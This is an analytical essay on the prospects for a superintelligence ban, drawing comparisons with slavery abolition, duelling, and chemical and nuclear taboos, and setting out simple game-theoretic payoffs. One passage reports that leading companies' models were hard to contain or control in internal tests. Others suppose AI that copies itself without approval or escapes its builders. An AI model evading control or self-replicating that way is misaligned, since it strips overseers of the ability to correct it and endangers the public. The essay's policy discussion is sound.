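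The convention's review conference in November 2026 followed that pattern. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted countries to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states supported a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and Russia still objected after an all-night session. On November 21, the conference settled for a mandate to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

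ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks are to continue until 2028. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, while activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

A hundred states is more than half of the UN's members, well past the one-third point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly. The norm did not spread that way in Geneva because the countries that mattered most had a veto. Supporters could now leave the convention and write their own treaty, as Canada did with land mines. A separate treaty might eventually embarrass the powers that stayed out, and the mine treaty did restrain the United States for about twenty-five years. This kind of slow pressure would work less well for superintelligence, since a single holdout that built it could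 cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

The Geneva talks are also weaker evidence about a superintelligence ban because Russia wants autonomous weapons that it expects to use against others. If its generals thought the weapons were likely to turn on Russia, as a superintelligence could, they might have given their diplomats different instructions.

### Would rivals sign?

People who expect no agreement on AI often argue that rivals limit a powerful technology only when they are about equal, or when one of them expects to lose the race. A country in the lead has no reason to give up its advantage, and a country slightly behind suspects that a freeze would keep it behind. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control is hardest to get when countries need it most, because the hostility that makes it necessary also prevents it.

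Nuclear history supports this view well. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had caught up.

Scher and colleagues hold that a shared fear of losing control of AI could be enough to bring about a ban. They call the temptation to cheat illusory because an uncontrolled AI would also kill whoever won the race to build it. They concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025, but believe both would act if their leaders understood the danger. The 1963 nuclear test ban partly supports them. The United States then had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet both signed after coming close to war.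 But the ban left out underground tests, which were hard to detect, and both countries went on developing new weapons.

Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth −1, and a halt is worth 0. A country that expects to win nine times out of ten values the race at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is more than a halt is worth, so it will refuse to halt. If both sides agree on the odds, both will accept a halt only when the odds are even.

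Now suppose that, with probability c, whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and that this does each country harm equal to 10. The race is then worth 0.8(1 − c) − 10c to the leader, which is negative once c exceeds about 7 percent, so even a strong favourite should prefer to stop. The figures are invented, but the parity argument does depend on c being small. The argument from fear works only if leaders believe the risk is not small. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent.

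Leaders may not think both sides are equally likely to lose control of their AI. An American president could believe that American companies will keep control of theirs and Chinese companies will not, while a Chinese leader believes the reverse. Each would then race harder out of fear of the other's AI. Fear would lead to an agreement only if each government feared losing control of its own country's AI.

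The chip controls add to the mistrust. They are the best tool for enforcing a ban, but the United States has so far used them to stay ahead of China. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to halt was meant to preserve that lead, much as foreign governments suspected Britain of using its campaign against the slave trade as an excuse to control the seas. To address this suspicion, the draft would give China an equal vote on the council, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would be giving up its technological lead. That is a lot to ask of Trump, who, according to Basu, increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

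A country that expects to lose the AI race could turn to sabotage instead of signing a ban. The threat of sabotage is dangerous, but it may strengthen the case for an agreement. If China could credibly threaten American data centres, an American lead in AI would be worth less, and the two countries would bargain on more equal terms.

Governments' actions in 2026 fit the parity argument better so far. Trump had heard serious warnings by September and still rejected international control, although he agreed to talk to China about accidents. His estimate of the danger could change, and some of the warnings now come from inside the industry he wants to protect. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

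## Whether campaigners, churches and scientists could spread an AI ban

None of the 1,171 employees who signed that letter could order a slowdown, so they appealed to people who could. Campaigners, clergy and scientists who want to prohibit superintelligence also largely depend on persuading others to act. They have won over lawmakers in several countries and worried many of the people who build AI, but so far they have changed how people talk about the technology far more than what companies build.

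### Petitions and parliaments

By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Its first signatories had little else in common. They included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* also lists Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, as an early signatory.

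This breadth helps keep the cause from belonging to one party, but the number of signatures is small for a worldwide petition. The British petitions of 1792 against the slave trade carried about 390,000 signatures in a country of roughly ten million people. For the same share of the world's population to sign, a petition would need about 300 million signatures, and signing is much easier now.

A month before the statement, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. In it, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, such as controlling nuclear weapons or copying itself without human approval. With less than a month left, governments are nowhere near an agreement.

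Campaigners have made more measurable progress in national parliaments. ControlAI, a British group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, had no contacts in Parliament when it began approaching members in December 2024. About three of its staff briefed lawmakers individually, and nearly half of those who had not already supported the cause signed its statement after a meeting. The statement had 125 signatories by May 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares this with eight other British campaigns and ranks it among the fastest. The comparison comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. The number of signatories is easy to check, but they asked for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, not a ban.

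Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit anyone in Britain from developing or operating superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on September 8, 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counts 15 former ministers among them. By May, 93 members of the two houses had signed the milder statement. The campaign may have lost some support by asking for a ban, but the letter also had less time to collect signatures.

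The government refused to back the bill, though it was still considering narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual members rarely become law in Britain without the government's help, and campaigners have little access to the ministers who could provide it. lgonza counts at least 530 documented ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

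In one of the eight comparison campaigns, Friends of the Earth began asking for a binding climate law in 2005 and got one in 2008, after around 200,000 people had written to their MPs. But most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem, whereas ControlAI first had to persuade MPs that superintelligence was possible.

Canadian lawmakers have made a stronger request than the 125 British signatories did. In ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, they ask Canada to negotiate a verifiable international ban on superintelligence. The signatories include Liberals, Conservatives and a member signing for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months.

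Britain and Canada could not stop American or Chinese companies by changing their own laws. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

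### What the public thinks

Many people in Britain and the United States tell pollsters they would support a ban. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 percent of British adults favoured outlawing smarter-than-human AI. That autumn, a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults found that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe. Campaign groups paid for both polls, and neither measured what people would give up for a ban. British households also supported ending slavery until sugar prices made that support expensive.

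Polls suggest that people in China are less worried about AI. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents expected AI products to do more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The question was about ordinary products, so a respondent who likes chatbots could still want to ban superintelligence. Ipsos' online samples in China also over-represent educated city dwellers. Still, campaigners cannot assume that the worry they find in London or Washington exists in Beijing, and even if it does, Chinese citizens could not vote out a government that ignored it.

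Some campaigners take British abolitionism as their model. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, points out in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that abolitionists changed public opinion very quickly, even though slavery was deeply embedded in the economy. The writer Anton Leicht opposes building a mass movement because he expects people with other complaints about AI to take it over and push for misguided policies. The abolitionists held their coalition together with a single demand, ending the slave trade. Today's critics of AI include striking screenwriters and people who live near data centres, and many of them would be satisfied by much less than a ban on superintelligence.

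### Could disgust starve the industry?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than formal regulation could. He expected people to become outraged when AI took the jobs of educated professionals, produced disturbing sexual material or helped someone commit murder. He thought decades of films about killer machines had already prepared them to think the worst of AI. Once enough people saw AI research as evil, he argued, the industry would lose what it needs to operate.

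Miller thought the AI industry would lose talent first. AI researchers are used to being admired and could find other well-paid careers, so many would leave if their friends and families were ashamed of them. Investors would then avoid AI companies as some now avoid tobacco, and banks, landlords and cloud providers would not want to be associated with them either. Laws would also become easier to enforce, because people who thought the work was evil would report colleagues who did it in secret.

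Critics replied that ordinary disapproval would not be enough. Many people look down on pornography, yet it is a huge business that employs skilled programmers. The critics argued that to stop AI, the stigma would have to be nearly universal and as strong as the one against incest. A weaker stigma would leave AI development to people who didn't mind being despised.

Miller answered that a few people can make a pornographic film cheaply, while a frontier AI company needs large investments and many specialists. This is a good answer, since any investor, supplier or specialist might refuse to take part. But companies can offer more money to those who are willing, and a national stigma can move the work abroad, since American disgust would do little to discourage a young engineer in Shenzhen whose parents were proud of the job.

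Outrage might also attach to the wrong act. Most of Miller's examples involve AI that people already use, and someone whose neighbour made a fake nude image of them will probably want a law against fake nudes. The danger that worries Miller most comes from training much more capable systems, which happens out of public view and has no obvious victim. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest campaigners have had to a vivid example, but Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she had to scroll a long way down her news to find it.

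### People who think a ban would be wrong

A stigma spreads less easily when respectable people believe the condemned act is good. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), for example, argues that humanity has a duty to create minds greater than its own, and that only a benevolent superintelligence could protect people from a hostile one. It also argues that a ban would fail because governments and investors want superintelligence too badly, and points out that companies ignored a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. If Western countries did stop, it argues, China or criminals would build superintelligence first.

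The warning about criminals is weak as long as frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. The warning about China is much stronger and is why most campaigners want an international ban. The claimed duty to build is harder to answer with evidence, because people who believe in it would feel proud of the work even if most others thought it wicked.

Other opponents take the dangers seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think AI could automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects on society to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change, so they want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They call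 this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. On this view, condemning everyone who trains advanced models would be a mistake, because people defending against AI misuse need good models too. Supporters of a ban reply that being able to recover from disasters helps only people who survive the first one. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a single AI system could do irreversible damage before anyone could respond. Campaigners will struggle to make building such a system shameful while serious researchers doubt that it could do such damage.

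### Popes, pastors and rabbis

Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which he presented on May 25, 2026. An encyclical is one of the most authoritative letters a pope can write. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* summarises his fear that AI will deepen inequality and concentrate power without ethical oversight. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI* reports that he also urged developers and politicians several times to slow down and reflect.

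Leo's strongest language is about war. JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* quotes his warning about autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond human reach to govern effectively". St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be 'disarmed' for humanity's sake* (2026) adds that he had heard similar warnings from people in the industry. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) highlights his line that "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable". This comes close to an outright moral prohibition, but only on handing decisions about killing to machines.

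The pope did not condemn building superintelligence in such direct terms. The Future of Life Institute would have had good reason to publicise an explicit ban, but it relied on inference instead. Will Jones, who leads its religious outreach, told The National (2026) that the pope's call to reject human replacement was a rebuke to companies trying to create smarter-than-human AI. Mirela Oliva, a philosopher at a Catholic university, told Axios that the letter was less a rejection of AI than a call to shape it around human dignity. Both readings are reasonable, so a Catholic engineer at an AI company could accept Oliva's and keep working there.

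Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, notes that Pope Leo was talking about a pause long before it became a public controversy in September 2026. But asking people to pause and reflect is different from telling them that their work is a sin. Leo has also attached no penalty to building AI, and even excommunication did not stop gentlemen from duelling.

Brookings' *Pope Leo's moral stance on AI could encourage greater oversight* says the pope has a platform unlike any other leader's, with 1.4 billion Catholics in the world, but finds it unclear how much his words will affect governments and businesses. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah welcomed the pope's criticism, but Anthropic went on training more capable models. In an X post quoted by The National, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks agreed that AI must serve humanity but asked how anyone would stop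 governments from using safety powers to censor and spy on citizens. The pope's influence is weak in China, where it may matter most, since the Pew Research Center estimates that only about 2 percent of adults there identify as Christian.

Some Protestants have been more specific than Leo. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump supporting AI that cures diseases and opposing autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Moore leads the Congress of Christian Leaders, which has endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as have an interfaith association, a teachers' union and the campaign group PauseAI. This could matter politically because evangelicals are among Trump's most loyal voters.

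The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the widest agreement on AI among faiths, and also the mildest. The Vatican launched it in 2020 as a set of principles such as transparency and fairness, and Microsoft and IBM were among its first signatories. In July 2024, Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim, Jewish and other religious leaders met in Hiroshima to sign it. Religious leaders can evidently agree about AI quickly, at least on principles that AI companies are also willing to sign.

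### The standing of people who build AI

Scientists have given the case for a ban much of its authority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* notes that the two most-cited living scientists signed the superintelligence statement. One is Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. The three winners do not agree on the danger, since LeCun has repeatedly dismissed fears of extinction.

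Politicians use the scientists' authority to argue for a ban. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that leaders have a duty to listen when the people building a technology warn that it could end humanity. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then recruit other countries.

Scientists may also be the best route into China. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists who met in Beijing proposed red lines for AI, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner from China. Three months later, Xi Jinping sent Yao a personal letter praising his teaching and research. The letter was not about AI safety, but few campaigners have that kind of recognition from Xi.

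The heads of the leading companies have moved some way towards the scientists' position. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. None of them signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. In September 2026, company heads joined the calls to slow down, and Barrett reported that technology executives were urging the UN to act. By the end of that month, their companies had signed the White House accord, which let them continue.

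Their employees are more worried. Axios reported that many no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 24, 2026). The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think they can fix this, while others want training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

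These employees resemble Alexander Hamilton, who wrote out his objections to duelling and then went to fight. Anyone who resigns gives up a large income and any influence over how colleagues build the next model, which will probably appear anyway. A company that stops alone faces the same problem. Imitation could solve this problem if the most admired people in the field refused to take part, but so far building frontier AI has mostly raised people's standing. Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for using AI to predict the structure of proteins, and *Time* made "the architects of AI" its person of the year for 2025. Hinton's reputation has not suffered since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, but there is little sign that scientists who stay lose respect either.

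### How biologists treated He Jiankui

Biologists have shown how a profession can punish a member who breaks its norms. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. More than 120 Chinese scientists signed a letter calling the work crazy before he told a conference in Hong Kong that he was proud of it.

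His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. China had guidelines against what he did, but it had no specific criminal penalty until 2021. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it.

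This is encouraging for supporters of an AI ban, because Chinese and Western scientists condemned the same act and a Chinese court punished it. But several American scientists had known of He's plans, and although at least one objected privately, none of them alerted the public. He was also easy to condemn because he had worked largely in secret, no government or large company depended on his results, and doctors had other ways to protect the girls from HIV. Scientists would find it harder to condemn frontier AI development, because thousands of respected researchers work at the companies doing it and would be condemning themselves.

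The norm against editing embryos has weakened since. He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research. In 2025, investors backed at least two American start-ups that hoped to make heritable editing safe enough to use. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman. It said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the method to be safe. In May 2025, three organisations of scientists and companies working on gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year moratorium, a sign that they no longer trusted the disapproval to hold.

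Many scientists had condemned He because the method was not yet safe, so investors could respect their objection and still pay for research to overcome it. The ban in the superintelligence statement also depends partly on safety. That condition made it easier for people who like technology to sign, but it also gives companies a respectable reason to keep working on superintelligence, as long as they describe the work as making it safe.

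## How AI differs from the practices that were abolished

Slaveholders also promised to make their practice less harmful. In 1823 the West Indian planters' representatives in London agreed that colonial slavery should become milder, which helped postpone abolition for a decade. Abolitionists could answer with evidence of floggings and falling slave populations. A company's promise to make superintelligence safe is harder to answer, because superintelligence hasn't been built yet and critics have no evidence of injuries from it.

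The table compares building superintelligence with the three abolished practices on five points that affect how easily a prohibition can spread.

| | Human sacrifice | Slavery | Duelling | Building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Mostly captives and slaves | Enslaved people | Men who agreed to fight | Possibly everyone, including the builder |
| Has the harm happened? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
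| How clear is the act? | Very clear | Clear, though owners could rename it | Very clear | Unclear until someone has done it |
| How easily can others see it? | Usually public | Hard to hide | Secluded, but with witnesses | Data centres are visible, the work inside them is not |
| What does an abstainer lose? | The expected favour of the gods | Income | Standing among equals | Income, standing and perhaps security |

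Campaigners against superintelligence can appeal to people's fear for their own lives. This gives them one advantage over the abolitionists, who had to make Britons care about strangers thousands of miles away. But duellists also risked their own lives, and fear of death alone did not stop them.

Slavery's victims could also describe what had happened to them, as Olaudah Equiano did to audiences across Britain, but nobody can testify about an AI disaster that is still hypothetical. People do sometimes condemn an act for its risk alone. Driving drunk is now shameful in many countries, although most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. But that norm gained much of its force from real deaths. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in California in 1980 after a driver with earlier convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter.

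The line around slavery was never perfectly clear. Britain turned its slaves into "apprentices", and Mauritanian officials have recorded slavery complaints as disputes over unpaid wages. But everyone could recognise the central case, a person whom someone else could sell. With AI, a forbidden model may differ from a permitted one only in having been trained for longer, by the same staff on the same chips.

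Abstaining from AI could also be more dangerous for a country. Britain gave up a good deal of income to suppress the slave trade, but Cuba and Brazil could not use their sugar profits to conquer Britain. A government that gives up advanced AI may fear that a rival will use the technology to build better weapons and defeat its army.

### The taboo on chemical weapons

Weapons are a closer match to AI than slavery is on this last point, because a government that gives up a weapon may have to fight an enemy that kept it. Governments have nevertheless come to treat chemical and nuclear weapons as almost unusable.

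At a conference in The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had developed them. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates agreed largely because they did not expect the ban to matter. The ban failed its first test in 1915, when Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban did not cover, and argued that gas was no crueller than artillery.

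The failed ban was still useful after the war, because diplomats could present new bans as reaffirming an old rule. The gas industry helped them by accident. Its lobbyists in the United States and Britain wildly exaggerated the danger of chemical weapons to win tariffs and to save the armies' gas departments, and the frightened public wanted the weapons banned. At a conference in Washington in 1921–22, the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. (AI companies that advertise how powerful their models will become may be making a similar mistake.)

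Germany, Britain and the United States did not use gas against one another's troops in the Second World War, and the usual explanation is that each feared retaliation. Price and Tannenwald reply that the United States also did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves on the Pacific islands, where it would have worked well and Japan could not have retaliated. They accept that fear of retaliation and the armies' lack of preparation both mattered, but argue that the armies were unprepared partly because the stigma against gas had stopped it from becoming a normal weapon.

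The taboo against poison gas protected some people better than others. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and claimed that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s and admitted it only in the last year of the war.

In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) points out that a chemical attack in Syria in August 2013 provoked an international response that more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not. Price also argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, since both sides in the war denied using gas. The denials showed that the norm existed, but they were poor evidence that Syria would obey it. Syria joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons that autumn, but international investigators concluded that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in April 2017.

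### The nuclear taboo

The norm against nuclear weapons developed after they had been used. Most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which American commanders treated as a continuation of the firebombing of Japanese cities. Price and Tannenwald describe how attitudes then changed slowly and unevenly. President Truman put the bomb under civilian control and dreaded having to use it again. President Eisenhower's administration tried to have small nuclear weapons treated like any other weapon, but when it discussed using them in Korea in 1953, it worried more about public opinion than about any material obstacle.

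During a crisis over two islands off the Chinese coast in 1958, some State Department officials thought Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was too keen to use nuclear weapons. They estimated how many civilians a small nuclear strike would kill, and this seems to have made him less keen. By the Gulf War of 1991, one senior official reportedly dismissed the nuclear option with "We just don't do things like that."

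Tannenwald also sets out a simpler explanation, that any rational government would want a convention against using nuclear weapons because they are uniquely destructive and there is no defence against them. The best evidence against this is that the United States held back during the first ten years of the nuclear age, when it had little retaliation to fear. But it also had few bombs at first, and Price and Tannenwald accept that shortages, doubts about effectiveness and luck all contributed. They are more convincing when they warn against inferring that a weapon was useless because nobody used it. American planners kept finding uses for nuclear weapons.

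Both taboos began as rules against use, which makes them easier to follow than a ban on superintelligence would be. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each can respect the taboo while keeping its bombs in case another country breaks it. A country that agreed never to build superintelligence would have nothing comparable in reserve if another country built it.

Governments eventually extended the chemical ban to possession, in a convention opened for signature in 1993. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023, 124 years after the conference in The Hague. By then the major powers had conventional weapons that could do most of the same jobs.

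### Testing the taboo with surveys

If people regarded nuclear weapons as unthinkable, they would reject them even when the weapons offered a clear advantage. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They asked American adults to imagine that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear bomb in a Syrian laboratory and that the United States could destroy it with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Different respondents read different odds of success. About 19 percent preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds of missile had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half preferred it when the conventional missiles had only a 45 percent chance.

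Sagan and Valentino ran a harsher test in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In their scenario, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, and the United States could end the resulting war by invading, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or by bombing the city of Mashhad. About 56 percent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million. When the bombs were conventional and would kill 100,000 civilians, 67 percent chose to bomb. Making the strike nuclear therefore reduced support by about 11 points, a small effect for a taboo.

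People who answer surveys will never have to order a nuclear strike. Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* explains the decisions of American governments, and officials may be more cautious than voters. In 2018, Reid Pauly studied the records of 26 American war games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the officials and experts who played were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. The players worried about reputation and precedent as well as retaliation.

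Most Britons and Americans favour a ban on superintelligence in polls, but the surveys suggest that support could fall sharply if a president told voters that China was about to win a war by using AI that the United States had refused to build.

### Technologies that people delayed or refused

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects evidence against the common assumption that someone will always build a useful technology. Countries started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon for scattering radioactive material. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

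Caution has also slowed technologies that would have been valuable in peacetime. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists nuclear power, human cloning and geoengineering, and points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures often became cautious about the same technologies without signing a treaty. These cases show that fairly ordinary obstacles often outweigh commercial demand, though Grace does not claim that all this caution was wise.

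It is hard to know how much to conclude from such lists. Maas argues that we underestimate restraint because an unbuilt weapon leaves few records, while people remember arms races. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned project would never have worked. Both points are fair, but a list of abandoned projects has the opposite bias because it leaves out everything people went on to build. Nobody has counted how many dangerous but useful technologies governments seriously considered, so we can't calculate what share they refused.

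Some of the projects on Maas's list also ended for reasons that had little to do with danger. In the early 1990s, for example, the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Researchers returned to the goal once their methods improved, so the decision delayed AI without settling whether anyone should build it.

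Maas thinks restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work before it earned any money, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI mostly doesn't meet these conditions. Several companies are building it, and they can sell each model while they work on the next. Nuclear-powered aircraft, by contrast, had no paying customers during development, and governments dropped them because of their cost and risk.

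### When building pays

A simple calculation shows why beliefs about danger matter so much more for AI than they did for slavery. Suppose other countries have agreed not to build superintelligence, and one government is deciding whether to build it in secret. Let G be what it would gain by leading, d the chance that others detect the project, and P the penalty if they do. Let r be the chance, as the government sees it, that the system causes a disaster, and L what the government itself would lose in one. Building pays if

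G > (d × P) + (r × L).

The table uses invented numbers. The gain is 10, the chance of detection is 50 percent, the penalty is 8 and the loss from a disaster is 100. The expected penalty is therefore always 4, and only the believed risk changes.

| Believed risk of disaster | Expected penalty | Expected loss from disaster | Total cost | Does building pay? | Would it pay without a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
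| 1 percent | 4 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 percent | 4 | 8 | 12 | No | Yes |
| 20 percent | 4 | 20 | 24 | No | No |

With these numbers, a government that puts the risk above 10 percent will not build because it wants to survive, even if nobody would punish it or consider building immoral. A government that puts the risk below 6 percent will build despite the penalty. The penalty changes the decision only for governments whose estimates fall between 6 and 10 percent. To stop the government that puts the risk at 1 percent, the others would have to raise the penalty from 8 to more than 18 or become much better at detection.

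A slave trader had little reason to weigh the risk of disaster in this way, because most of the suffering fell on the captives. Only penalties, falling profits or conscience could stop him. He and the abolitionists also agreed that he was buying and selling people, but disagreed about whether it was wrong. With AI, nearly everyone agrees that destroying humanity would be wrong, but they disagree about whether a particular project might do it.

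A moral rule could still matter in the middle of the range. L includes only the builder's own losses, but a government that believes the risk is 3 percent and builds anyway also exposes billions of people to that risk without their consent. Those people could reasonably condemn it, much as people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, but they would first have to believe the risk was real.

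The calculation also assumes that nobody else is building. Grace drops this assumption in a game between two players, again with invented payoffs. A player who builds loses 1, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. If either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster, in which both lose 10 and neither takes anything from the other. If the other player abstains, abstaining is worth 0 and building is worth −1 on average, so abstaining is better. But if the other player builds, building is better, because it is worth −6 on average and abstaining is worth −10.

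Each player should therefore copy the other, as duellists did. With Grace's payoffs, this holds when the risk is between 45 and 90 percent. A player should always build if the risk is below that range and never build if it is above. This may be why company leaders who have signed warnings about extinction keep training larger models. A treaty could assure such leaders that others will stop, but they would want to be able to check.

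### Drawing a line that inspectors can check

The British navy had a similar difficulty with ships that had not yet loaded any captives. An 1835 treaty with Spain solved it by letting courts condemn a ship for its equipment, such as shackles or far more water casks than its crew could need. The rule worked because slavers could not carry hundreds of people across the Atlantic without water.

Governments and campaigners have mostly used limits for AI based on the number of operations used to train a model, like those in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A company can estimate this number before training starts, and the chips needed for a large training run are hard to hide. California's AI safety law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

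Unlike slavers, AI developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities with less computation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Companies normally keep such figures secret.

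Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face outside regulation (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that this would burden smaller developers and says the cutoff is about a hundredth of what the leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures show that smaller models can also be dangerous enough to worry about, though Sacks may be right about how much compute the largest models use.

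The outlook is worse for treaties that depend on tracking chips, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Scher and colleagues' figures for their draft treaty imply that 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year. At 2025 prices those chips would cost about $100 million, roughly the price of a fighter jet. But a hidden project would also need Anthropic's training methods, which are secret. One reply to backslashN notes that Kaplan's statement covers only most Claude models, so the strongest may well have taken more than 10^26. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is far below these figures, though it would protect less as training methods improve.

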